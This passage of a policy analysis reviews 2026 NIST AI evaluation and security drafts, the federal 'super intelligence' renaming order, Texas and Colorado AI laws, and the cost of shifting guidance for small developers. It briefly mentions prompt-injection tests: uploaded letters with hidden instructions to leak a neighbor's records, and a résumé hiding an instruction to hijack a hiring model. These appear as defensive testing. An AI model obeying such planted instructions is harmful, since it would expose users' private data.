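AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), goes further into the statistics and proposes using generalized linear mixed models. In a simple model of this kind, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An AI model with ability 2 would get a question of difficulty 0 right about 88% of the time, and a question of difficulty 2 right half the time. NIST illustrated the method with results from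 22 leading models on three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. A company without a statistician will probably use the simpler calculation, which is much better than none.

Benchmarks can still mislead. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), written by researchers who study the reliability of AI agents, argues that accuracy alone isn't enough. An assistant might answer the same eviction question correctly one day and wrongly the next, and an average score can hide that inconsistency. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests.

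The draft has already influenced guidance beyond the United States. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a guide for outside evaluators that builds on it, with advice on designing, coding, running and debugging automated tests. Use of the draft's methods therefore depends somewhat less on whether NIST finishes it.

### AI 200-2: how to decide what to test

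NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a four-stage method for designing a whole assessment around an organization's goals. A team can run a benchmark perfectly and still test something irrelevant to those goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

NIST's vocabulary takes some getting used to. An organization tests its system through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks". Roughly, the Blocks are the separate things it needs to know about, and the Events and Tools are how it finds out. If the tenant company wanted to know whether its assistant gives safe advice about eviction, its plan might look like this:

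- **Correctness:** run the 200-question benchmark.
- **Understanding:** ask 15 tenants to use the assistant on an invented dispute, then explain what they would do next.
- **Privacy:** upload letters containing hidden instructions to reveal a neighbor's records.
- **Handing over:** read a month of trial conversations to see whether the assistant sends people to a human when it should.

Suppose six of the 15 tenants read "you have 14 days to respond" as an order to move out within 14 days. The assistant's answer was correct, so it would pass the benchmark, but those tenants might leave homes they had a right to stay in. NIST designed the method to assess "real-world impact and outcomes", so it is well suited to this sort of problem.

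Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, warns compliance staff against treating the framework as a pass/fail exercise. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute, contrasts it with "one-size-fits-all tests". That is sensible advice, but a company with no evaluator on staff might prefer such a test. NIST includes a worked example and practical guidance, which should help, though the company still has to work out the right things to measure.

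A small team could use the two drafts together, AI 200-2 to make its plan and AI 800-2 to carry out the benchmark part of it.

### Who is the rest for?

Much of the security guidance is for ordinary organizations. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defense, and stopping attacks that use AI. NIST's control overlays are more specific and adapt its general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular uses of AI. *Developing the NCCoE Chatbot* (Booth, Grayson and colleagues) may give the tenant company the quickest help, because it describes the technical and security lessons from building a similar product.

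NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the October 2026 practices for a narrower audience, mainly organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Some of the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents, but most small companies aren't the main readers. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. They are the clearest finished list of things to do in the table.

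IR 8621 is more relevant to small companies, but its content is less finished. It reports what people at NIST's May 2026 workshop said about attacks on AI systems and about harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It leaves for future work the task of clarifying who is responsible for what among model developers, deployers and users. If a flaw in somebody else's model makes the tenant assistant leak rent records, the company needs to know who investigates and who tells the tenants, which a workshop report can't settle.

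NIST is preparing more guidance on AI agents. In its April webinar slides, NIST (2026) described an agent standards initiative and work on identifying software agents and controlling what they can access. In March, NIST said it had received about 400 submissions on agent security and was planning guidelines. It was also planning guidelines on "anti-distillation" practices, which stop others from training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The anti-distillation guidelines would mostly help the owners of the strongest models, and might hinder small developers who use distillation.

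Only the October practices and perhaps the November draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, seem to be written mainly for people working with the most advanced models. So the center's focus on national security hasn't led NIST to write mainly for big developers. The bigger problem for small companies is that much of the guidance they could use is unfinished.

### Has work on social harms stalled?

Seven of the 13 documents are mainly about security or incidents, and six are mainly about measurement. None is mainly about bias, misinformation or environmental damage. This fits the idea that technical work continues under Trump while work on social harms has stalled, but there are exceptions to both trends.

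ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is the clearest exception among the measurement work. It covers both good and bad effects of deploying AI. NIST also cited the Generative AI Profile in AI 700-2, its November 2025 report on the program, four months after the White House asked for changes to the AI RMF. AI 200-2 is a partial exception, since a company could use it to test whether its product works worse for some groups. But unlike the AI RMF, it is mainly a method for building assessments, so the company might have to think of that test itself.

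NIST also still includes reducing bias in its general account of good AI. Its page about testing lists "mitigation of harmful bias" among the characteristics to measure, in text that NIST has otherwise updated to say "SI systems".

The misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, concern security but are still a draft, so a security subject evidently doesn't guarantee that NIST will finish a document.

It's hard to say how much of the pattern comes from the change of president. President Biden's main assignments to NIST were also technical, and the agency may be better at writing about things it can measure in a laboratory. But the White House has named misinformation and diversity as subjects to remove from the AI RMF, so NIST staff would be taking a serious risk if they started a new guide to either one.

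### What does Executive Order 14434 change?

Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that agencies must replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports, policy documents and other non-statutory materials, as far as the law permits. Existing laws, regulations, contracts, grants and older documents stay as they are unless changed separately.

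The legal definition hasn't changed. Trump defined super intelligence (SI) as whatever the National AI Initiative Act already counts as AI. That covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals set by people, including ordinary spam filters. The National Institutes of Health notice *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) copies the statutory wording but replaces "Artificial" with "[Super]".

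That is odd because Trump justified the new term by pointing to the most advanced systems. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" in the technology industry usually means a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. Someone at the tenant company who sees a title about "SI incidents" could reasonably assume that it is unrelated to a chatbot for renters.

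The definition may change. The science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one and any changes to the legal definition of AI, but no proposal appears to have become public by early December. Wiley expects any proposal to affect the 2020 Act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind NIST's standards work. Congress would have to pass the changes before they took effect. Until then, according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?*, the practical problem is managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not all.

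#### Titles, numbers and searches

NIST's newer titles use "SI" even for older events. NIST held its incident workshop in May, four months before the order, but the report calls it a workshop on "SI Incident Management". AI 200-2, issued in August, keeps "AI" in its title and number. Searching for only one of the terms will therefore miss some of the 2026 guidance.

"SI" is also a particularly awkward search term at NIST, which publishes guides to the International System of Units (SI), the modern metric system. SP 800-53, the catalog behind the AI control overlays, also uses "SI" to label its System and Information Integrity controls. One of these, SI-4, covers monitoring a computer system, whether or not it contains any AI.

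NIST has also changed its document numbers. Its 2025 report on attacks against AI was AI 100-2, and the November 2026 draft of the successor is SP 2400-102. A company whose security manual cites the old number could easily miss the successor, although the main title is the same. The new numbers can also mislead readers because they don't always correspond to the old ones. NIST gave the number SP 2400-801 to its new draft on uplift, not to the unfinished misuse guidelines, which were numbered AI 800-1.

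Because the new series name, "SP 2400", contains neither "AI" nor "SI", a future president could change the term again without giving NIST a reason to renumber the documents. Older numbers such as AI 800-2 could still change for that reason, so a careful citation should also include the title and date.

#### How far has the new term spread?

Some agencies moved quickly. A State Department cable extended the wording change to emails, speeches and job titles, but not to legal language or historical records, according to *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). NASA employees raised concerns as top officials pushed to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026).

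By early December, Giella found that agencies had mostly complied but were still mixing "super intelligence" and "AI". A State Department page called one program its flagship effort on "Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department announced awards for super intelligence in science, but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions.

Some of this mixture may be due to carelessness, but full compliance would also produce one, because the order doesn't change old documents or laws. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for the most advanced models. Small companies will probably have to search for both terms for years, even if a later president drops the new one.

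## What happens to state laws and contracts that cite NIST guidance when it changes?

When NIST revises a document, a law or contract that cites the "latest version" changes with it, while one that names a fixed edition stays the same. As of December 2026, this probably matters more for contracts than for the Texas and Colorado AI laws. The Texas law is in force, but its NIST clause protects companies only in a narrow situation. Colorado's 2024 law would have given NIST's framework a bigger role, but the state repealed the law before it took effect. Neither law let a company use NIST's guidance as a defense against ordinary discrimination claims.

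### How voluntary advice gains legal weight

The AI RMF is voluntary, but lawmakers can reward companies that follow it. They can tell courts to presume that these companies took reasonable care, so that the state has to prove otherwise. They can also create an affirmative defense, which lets a company avoid liability if it proves that it followed the framework. A weaker option is to make the framework one factor in judging whether a company's precautions were reasonable.

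Contracts are simpler. Suppose a landlord's contract requires the ten-person company with the tenant assistant to run "a risk management program consistent with the NIST AI RMF". If the company doesn't, the landlord may be able to end the contract or claim damages.

In either case, someone has to decide what counts as following the framework. Because NIST set no pass marks, a company would have to show which outcomes it chose, why, and what it did about them, and competent lawyers could easily disagree about whether that was enough.

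### What Texas protects

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or unlawfully discriminating against a protected group. Only the state attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. After that, a continuing violation carries a penalty of $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

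A company isn't liable if it discovers the violation through:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or anyone else who believes there is a violation;
- testing, including red-teaming;
- following guidelines set by state agencies;
- an internal review, if it "substantially complies" with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognized framework.

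Under the Texas test, a company needs to have followed a framework only if it found the problem through internal review, so a company that found the same problem by red-teaming doesn't need to have followed any NIST guidance. Texas lawmakers also cited the Profile rather than the AI RMF itself, so the AI RMF rewrite that the White House ordered won't directly change the test unless NIST revises the Profile too.

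The clause also has limited use because most of the act's bans on private companies cover only intentional conduct. If the tenant assistant accidentally gives one group worse answers, the company hasn't broken the act's discrimination ban and doesn't need a defense. A company that set out to discriminate would struggle to claim that it discovered the violation through an internal review. The clause probably helps most when an employee has built something illegal without telling anyone.

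### What Colorado planned, and what it did instead

Colorado relied on NIST more heavily in its 2024 AI act. Companies needed a risk management program if they used high-risk AI, meaning AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs and housing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024) required the program to be reasonable given the "latest version" of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, as well as the company's size and other factors. Companies with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they didn't train the system on their own data and met other conditions.

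The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Enrolled* (2024) also offered a defense to a company that found and fixed a violation, provided it complied with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that met the state's conditions. If the company found the violation by red-teaming, the testing had to be red-teaming as "defined or used" by NIST. Lawmakers didn't specify a document or edition for that definition, and NIST's guidance on red-teaming was still changing.

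None of this took effect. The state moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, then sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the suit on the company's side on 24 April. Three days later, a federal magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' joint request, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

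| Law | Version of NIST guidance | Alternatives | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas H.B. 149 | "Most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile | Another recognized framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | "Latest version" of the AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 (for the defense, only together with the AI RMF), an equivalent framework, or one the attorney general chose | Repealed before it took effect |
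| Colorado SB 26-189 | None | None | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't mention NIST, ISO or any risk management framework. A comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* shows that lawmakers dropped the required risk management programs and impact assessments. Companies that use AI in important decisions will instead have to tell people about it, explain unfavorable results within 30 days and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. A company that spent 2025 matching its procedures to the AI RMF to qualify for Colorado's legal defense won't get that defense, though it may have a better product.

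The new start date of 1 January also looks fairly firm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay it, but the attorney general's draft rules kept the date in October, and Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave it on 20 November. Businesses had asked for more time, but the cover letter to the rules promises only that enforcement will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this promise isn't binding. The objection is fair, since an attorney general can drop an informal policy about as easily as a federal agency can withdraw guidance.

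### Fixed edition or latest version?

A fixed reference names one edition, such as "NIST AI RMF 1.0, January 2023". A company can save a copy and know that the text won't change until lawmakers or the parties to the contract change it. But the text gets old, and replacing an outdated edition might take a long time. The Texas Legislature, for example, holds regular sessions only every other year.

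A moving reference such as "latest version" avoids this problem, but it lets NIST, and whoever gives NIST instructions, change a state's legal test without a vote in that state. The Texas clause has no transition period, and neither did Colorado's, so a company could fall out of compliance as soon as NIST publishes a new edition.

Texas lawmakers also didn't specify whether the "most recent version" means the one in force when the violation happened, when the company found it or when the case reached court. They left open what happens if NIST withdraws the Profile without replacing it. A court might use the last edition, and the company could also try to rely on another recognized framework.

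Even a new title could cause a dispute. The Texas clause gives the Profile's full title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST now has to write "super intelligence" in new documents. A court would probably accept a retitled successor as the most recent version, but a small company might have to pay a lawyer to confirm this.

### If NIST drops bias or the environment

Suppose NIST's revised AI RMF leaves out MEASURE 2.11, on evaluating bias, and MEASURE 2.12, on environmental impact. The table lists what a company would then have to show under different clauses in hypothetical contracts. Each contract requires the company to address every subcategory that applies to its product.

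| Clause | Bias | Environmental impact |
|---|---|---|
| Contract citing AI RMF 1.0 | Evaluation results, or a reason why the item doesn't apply | An assessment, or a reason why the item doesn't apply |
| Contract citing the latest AI RMF | Nothing under MEASURE 2.11 | Nothing under MEASURE 2.12 |
| Texas internal review clause | No change unless NIST also revises the Profile | No change unless NIST also revises the Profile |
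| Colorado's 2024 program duty, if it had survived | A program for managing discrimination risks, because the act itself required one | Nothing |

The tenant company might have one landlord whose contract cites version 1.0 and another whose contract cites the latest version. It would have to keep checking whether its assistant answers people who are still learning English as well as it answers fluent speakers for the first landlord, but not for the second. Because both landlords use the same assistant, testing it for only one of them would make little sense, so the company would probably follow the older version for both.

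Deletions are easier to handle than additions when a contract cites the "latest version" of NIST guidance. A company that keeps testing for bias after NIST drops the subject is doing more than the contract requires, which is rarely a breach. But if a later president had NIST restore the bias item, or NIST added ten new outcomes for AI agents, the company would immediately have more work to do, at a price it had agreed to before anyone knew about that work.

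Companies relying on the AI RMF could also have kept Colorado's 2024 defense if NIST had removed bias from the framework, even though the act's requirements were largely about discrimination. A company using some other framework had to show that the framework was at least substantially equivalent to those requirements, but a company using the AI RMF together with ISO/IEC 42001 did not.

### What would anti-discrimination law still require?

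NIST's edits to the AI RMF don't change civil rights law, so the tenant company and its landlords must still obey federal and state fair housing laws.

Texas's AI act does little to enforce them. Suppose the assistant gives worse answers to people who are still learning English. Under the act, unequal results between protected groups don't by themselves prove intent to discriminate. But that limit applies only to the act's discrimination ban, so it doesn't settle whether the same results would break a housing law.

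Colorado's new law is more explicit. Complying with its AI rules is no defense to a claim under any other law. Developers and the companies that use their products can both be liable for discrimination, in proportion to their fault. A question-answering assistant is probably exempt from the new rules if the company doesn't offer it for decisions about people and its terms of use forbid that use. But if the company adds a feature that ranks rental applicants, the product will almost certainly be covered, because leasing a home is one of the subjects the law lists.

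The new law also prevents contracts from making a developer pay for its customer's unlawful discrimination in these decisions, or the customer pay for the developer's, although both can still buy insurance. This could help a ten-person supplier, because a large landlord can't use its bargaining power to make the supplier pay for the landlord's discrimination. But the supplier can't make the landlord pay if the supplier's ranking feature is at fault.

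MEASURE 2.11 would therefore be worth following even if NIST removed it, because a company that tests for bias can find a legal problem before a tenant's lawyer does. Removing the environmental item would mainly affect contracts, since neither state's AI act requires anyone to assess environmental impact.

### Does ISO/IEC 42001 protect a company instead?

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI, and independent auditors can certify that a company meets it. It is an attractive substitute for the AI RMF because the White House can't order edits to it, but it gives a company little legal protection in either state.

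The Texas act doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001, but the standard very likely counts as an internationally recognized framework. A company following it could use the internal review defense without following NIST's Profile. Under Colorado's 2024 act, a company could have used the standard alone as the reference for its risk management program. To use that act's defense, a company following only ISO/IEC 42001 would have had to prove that the standard was substantially equivalent to the act's requirements. The new Colorado law offers no defense for following any framework.

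Both states also designed these defenses only for cases that the attorney general brings, so a company could not use them against a tenant suing over housing discrimination. The certificate might still help the company show that it had been careful, but it covers how the company manages AI, not whether the assistant treated that tenant fairly.

### Federal buyers want something different

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, the day he released the AI Action Plan. The order requires agencies to buy only large language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts model outputs. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor didn't meet these requirements and didn't fix the problem in time, the vendor must pay the cost of removing the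 system. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order.

A company could therefore have a city contract that cites AI RMF 1.0, which includes bias evaluation, and a federal contract that forbids "woke" outputs. These requirements conflict less than they seem to, because the order restricts developers who intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, and measuring errors by group doesn't do that. If the tenant company finds that its assistant gives wrong answers to people who are learning English and corrects those answers, the assistant becomes more accurate, which a federal buyer should also want.

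A real conflict arises when a company changes outputs for reasons other than accuracy. For example, one customer might ask for an image generator adjusted so that pictures of lawyers always show an even mix of men and women, and a federal agency might reject that adjustment. The order binds only companies that sell language models to the government, but it could also affect smaller developers if the big developers whose models they use adjust those models to suit federal buyers.

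### The order against state AI laws

Trump went after the state laws themselves in the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), which he signed in December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Congress had rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws that July. So the order relies on lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

- The Justice Department sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
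- The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States on the list lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. The law firm Baker Botts put the total at about $21 billion.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
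- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

The Commerce list and the trade commission's statement were due by 11 March 2026, and both were still overdue on 24 April, when Axios published *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). A trade commission spokesman said its statement would come out "very soon". In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier.

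The lawsuits have had more effect. In the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's act, arguing that its diversity provisions violated equal protection. The state replaced the act within three weeks. But Colorado lawmakers had been trying to revise the act since 2024, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, and the replacement passed 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. The lawsuit probably affected the timing more than the decision to change the law.

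The department has since backed xAI against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. In August, a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

Texas is a less obvious target because its discrimination ban requires intent, but enforcement there still depends partly on the federal government. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), the governor told state agencies to take whatever action is necessary to protect federal funding if federal law ever prohibits states from enforcing AI rules. If that happened, a company that had carefully followed the latest Profile could find that Texas was no longer enforcing the act that made the Profile worth citing.

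## What does unsteady guidance cost a smaller developer, and what can it do about it?

When federal guidance changes, a smaller developer probably loses more relative to its size than a large one, though nobody appears to have measured the difference for AI guidance. Most of the loss is staff time. A company can avoid some of it with little effort by keeping good records and saving copies of the guidance. But saved copies can't replace work that people have to keep doing, such as testing new models.

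### Why the burden is unequal

Checking a new edition takes a minimum amount of time regardless of company size. The Generative AI Profile alone contains more than 200 suggested actions, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), and after an edit someone has to work out which ones still apply. A large company can give that job to a specialist, but at a small one it probably goes to an engineer, who then has less time for engineering.

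Large developers also have people to ask, because five of them have testing agreements with the center and their staff already talk to federal testers. Small developers mostly have to rely on public comments. A trade group for small software companies commented on NIST's drafts of the secure software companion (The App Association, 2024) and the Generative AI Profile. Such comments give small companies some influence over new documents, but don't help them find out why an agency later dropped a passage.

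The clearest case of this problem comes from outside NIST. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against job discrimination. On 27 January 2025, a week after President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, it removed AI documents from its website, according to *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (Cullen, 2025). The Labor Department also removed some of its own. *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025), an alert from the law firm Cooley, lists the missing documents, including one on how AI hiring tools can unlawfully screen out people with disabilities.

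The EEOC had published that document in May 2022, seventeen months before Biden signed his order. A small company could guess that the removal was political, because it followed Trump's instruction to review Biden-era AI policy. The disability law hadn't changed, but the company couldn't tell whether officials had also found mistakes in the advice.

### What small developers have said

In March 2026, The App Association (2026) told the center that the main obstacles for small businesses were "uncertainty, fragmentation, and high fixed costs", not unwillingness to manage risk. It asked for templates and a baseline of practices that most developers could manage, with stricter practices for riskier products. It also asked the center to fit new advice to existing frameworks instead of creating a parallel one. In 2025 comments on an AI export program, it had also asked the government not to design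 everything around the largest cloud companies.

This is good evidence that small developers need guidance they can use, but weaker evidence about changes of administration, which the group didn't mention. By "uncertainty", the group may have meant vague advice rather than advice that keeps changing.

Hugging Face (2025), which runs the most widely used platform for sharing AI models, told the White House that questions in the AI RMF had "directly shaped" its documentation and evaluation tools. It also asked the government to expand NIST's role. If many small developers use Hugging Face's tools, a change to the framework could eventually affect developers who have never read it.

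Neither Hugging Face nor the App Association treated the subjects the White House listed for deletion as unwelcome. Hugging Face cited the framework's attention to resource use as a reason to choose efficient models. The App Association's own AI principles, which it attached to its 2026 comments, recommend diversity, equity and inclusion practices for dealing with harmful bias.

Other small companies' representatives liked the new policy. The start-up group Engine told Congress in 2024 that start-ups "routinely look to" expert guidance, and named the AI RMF as a useful example. Yet in its *Startup News Digest 07/25/25* (2025), Engine welcomed the AI Action Plan for what it offered on regulation, computing power and open source, even though the plan contains the order to rewrite that framework. These positions may be consistent, since a start-up that can't afford computing time may reasonably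 care more about getting it than about the wording of GOVERN 3.

Some founders defended the testing institute. In March 2025 the AI Innovators Alliance (2025) wrote to the White House and the commerce secretary that the government needed better ways to measure advanced AI, and that this was the institute's job. Eric Gastfriend, a start-up founder, said the institute helped start-ups through research, partnerships and standards. But Gastfriend also runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), so he isn't a typical founder.

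### What studies of other policies suggest

Economists have studied policy uncertainty mainly in areas like trade and taxes. An International Monetary Fund working paper, *Uncertainty and the Employment Dynamics of Small and Large Businesses* (2015), found that greater uncertainty slowed job growth at smaller businesses but had little or no effect on large ones. Du and Yuan (2025), in *SMEs under uncertainty*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that large firms have more buffers and better access to policymakers. They also found that sudden or badly explained changes disrupt firms, while gradual clarification lets them adapt.

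The results are mixed, though. Du and Yuan cite a study in which some Japanese start-ups, especially those with venture capital, kept investing or invested more when uncertainty rose. They also warn that most research covers large firms, and that few studies look at how the clarity and timing of announcements affect companies.

For *Effects of Tariff Uncertainty on the Outlook of Small and Medium-sized Businesses*, Andrade, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 600 American firms with up to 500 workers in each of three waves. In April 2025, they asked a random sample to imagine that their uncertainty had gone up or down. Surprisingly, imagining less uncertainty made the firms much more optimistic about things like hiring and investment, but imagining more didn't make them similarly pessimistic. The researchers suggest that the damage may already have peaked.

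If AI guidance works the same way, NIST could help small developers a lot by announcing a date for the new AI RMF, even if another month without one would do little harm. But this is only an analogy. A company has to pay a tariff but can ignore the AI RMF, so I expect unsteady guidance to do much less harm.

### The case that it hardly matters

Anyone can save a public document, and a sound method remains useful after a president leaves office. For example, the EEOC's removed guidance endorsed the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring tool may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favored group's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Disparate Impact Blow Makes AI Bias Claims Even Tougher*.

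Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women for interviews. The women's rate is 42 / 60 = 70% of the men's, so the result fails the test even if the web page has been deleted.

Even small companies without a lawyer could also get free help quickly. The day after the EEOC removed its guidance, Cullen reported that experts advised companies not to change their plans. Within weeks, Cooley explained which laws still applied.

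Old guidance can do harm too. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, had a language model play four roles at a lender, from executive to system owner, and apply the AI RMF to difficult cases. They had a language model score the 120 responses. The framework fitted a conventional loan-scoring model better than an assistant that helps staff assess loans, where a lot depends on how much the staff rely on it. Because the employees were simulated, the study can't show how real ones would behave, but it gives some reason to think that keeping the 2023 text forever would be a mistake.

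Many companies also have bigger problems than changing guidance. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that companies increasingly use guidelines and toolkits, but their staff still lack training, support from the organization and advice that fits their own products. Only two of the studies included controlled experiments, so it's hard to say how much any guideline improves a product or how much a company loses when the guideline changes.

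I find this case convincing for methods like the four-fifths calculation, but not for legal protection, which a saved copy can't preserve. When the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action in July 2026, employers could no longer defend themselves by showing that they had relied on the guidelines in good faith, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026).

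Agencies can also lose expertise. The EEOC has cut the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). A tool that recommends six of ten men and four of ten women fails the four-fifths test because of a difference of two people. A company without a statistician may need someone to explain that such a difference could easily be due to chance.

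The argument about old guidance also supports only some changes. Revising the AI RMF to work better for AI assistants would be worth the trouble, but removing references to climate change wouldn't help with that.

### A twenty-person hiring company

Suppose a twenty-person company adapts the open model GLM-5.2 to read job applications and suggest whom to interview. An engineer and a product manager each spend five hours a week on safety and compliance. The table lists six federal resources they might use, one of each main kind, with an assessment of each as of December 2026.

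| Resource | Available? | Notice and reasons? | Technical grounds? | Up to date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: AI RMF 1.0 | Yes | Partly: a warning, but no draft or date | Mostly, though not for the ordered deletions | No, unchanged since January 2023 |
| Security practices: SP 800-218A | Apparently | No known change to judge | Yes | Unclear, dates from July 2024 |
| Testing guide: AI 800-2 | Yes, as a draft | Yes, NIST took comments | Yes | Recent but unfinished |
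| Software tool: Dioptra | Apparently | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Test result: the center's GLM-5.2 evaluation | Yes | No, officials haven't explained the reported halt | Yes | Only for this model |
| Legal advice: the EEOC's 2023 document on AI hiring tools | Not on the EEOC's website | Little or none | Partly | No |

None of the six clearly passes all four tests. AI 800-2 comes closest, even though it's a draft. The GLM-5.2 evaluation is useful because it covers hijacking, which an applicant could attempt by hiding an instruction in a résumé. The EEOC document was the most relevant to this product but does worst on the tests. I marked its technical grounds "partly" because it combined a simple statistical test with the agency's reading of the law.

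That reading is now even less secure. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, which survived several changes of president. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC sent its own plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but doesn't appear to have completed the rescission by early December.

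So long-standing guidance isn't safe either. But the law behind it still applies, and National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs and state regulators can still sue over hiring procedures with unequal results. The hiring company should keep running the calculation. If it finds a gap, it should look for the cause, such as the model marking people down for career breaks, and check whether that feature predicts job performance. Raising one group's scores just to close the gap could be illegal.

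#### How many hours would a change take?

These numbers are illustrative guesses. "Withdrawn" assumes the company saved a copy. For the test result, it means the center publishes nothing about the next model the company wants to use.

| Resource | Hours if rewritten | Hours if withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | 30 | 10 |
| SP 800-218A | 16 | 12 |
| AI 800-2 | 20 | 6 |
| Dioptra | 24 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 evaluation | 4 | 80 |
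| EEOC document | 16 | 24 |
| Total | 110 | 192 |

A company can face more work when an agency rewrites a stable document than when it withdraws it. For a rewrite of the AI RMF, I assumed six hours to compare the editions, half an hour for each of the 40 subcategories that the company uses, and four hours to update what it tells customers. If NIST withdrew the framework, the company could keep using its copy and would mainly have to explain this to customers.

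Dioptra and the model evaluation, however, account for 140 of the 192 hours in the last column. The company would have to move its tests to other software or maintain Dioptra itself, and one engineer would need about two weeks to test the next model.

The company spends ten hours a week on safety, so 110 hours of rewrites would take it eleven weeks. A large developer with 50 full-time safety staff has 2,000 hours a week. Even if the same rewrites took ten times as many hours because it had more products, its staff could finish them in just over half a week. All six resources are unlikely to change in one year, but a single rewrite of the AI RMF would still take up three weeks of the small company's safety work.

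The table leaves out the consequences of guessing wrong. If the company had taken the EEOC's removal of guidance to mean it could stop testing for bias, it would have saved some hours in 2025 but might have sold its customers a tool that exposed them to lawsuits. A later administration could also bring the guidance back, and the company would have to rebuild the testing it had dropped.

### What the company can do

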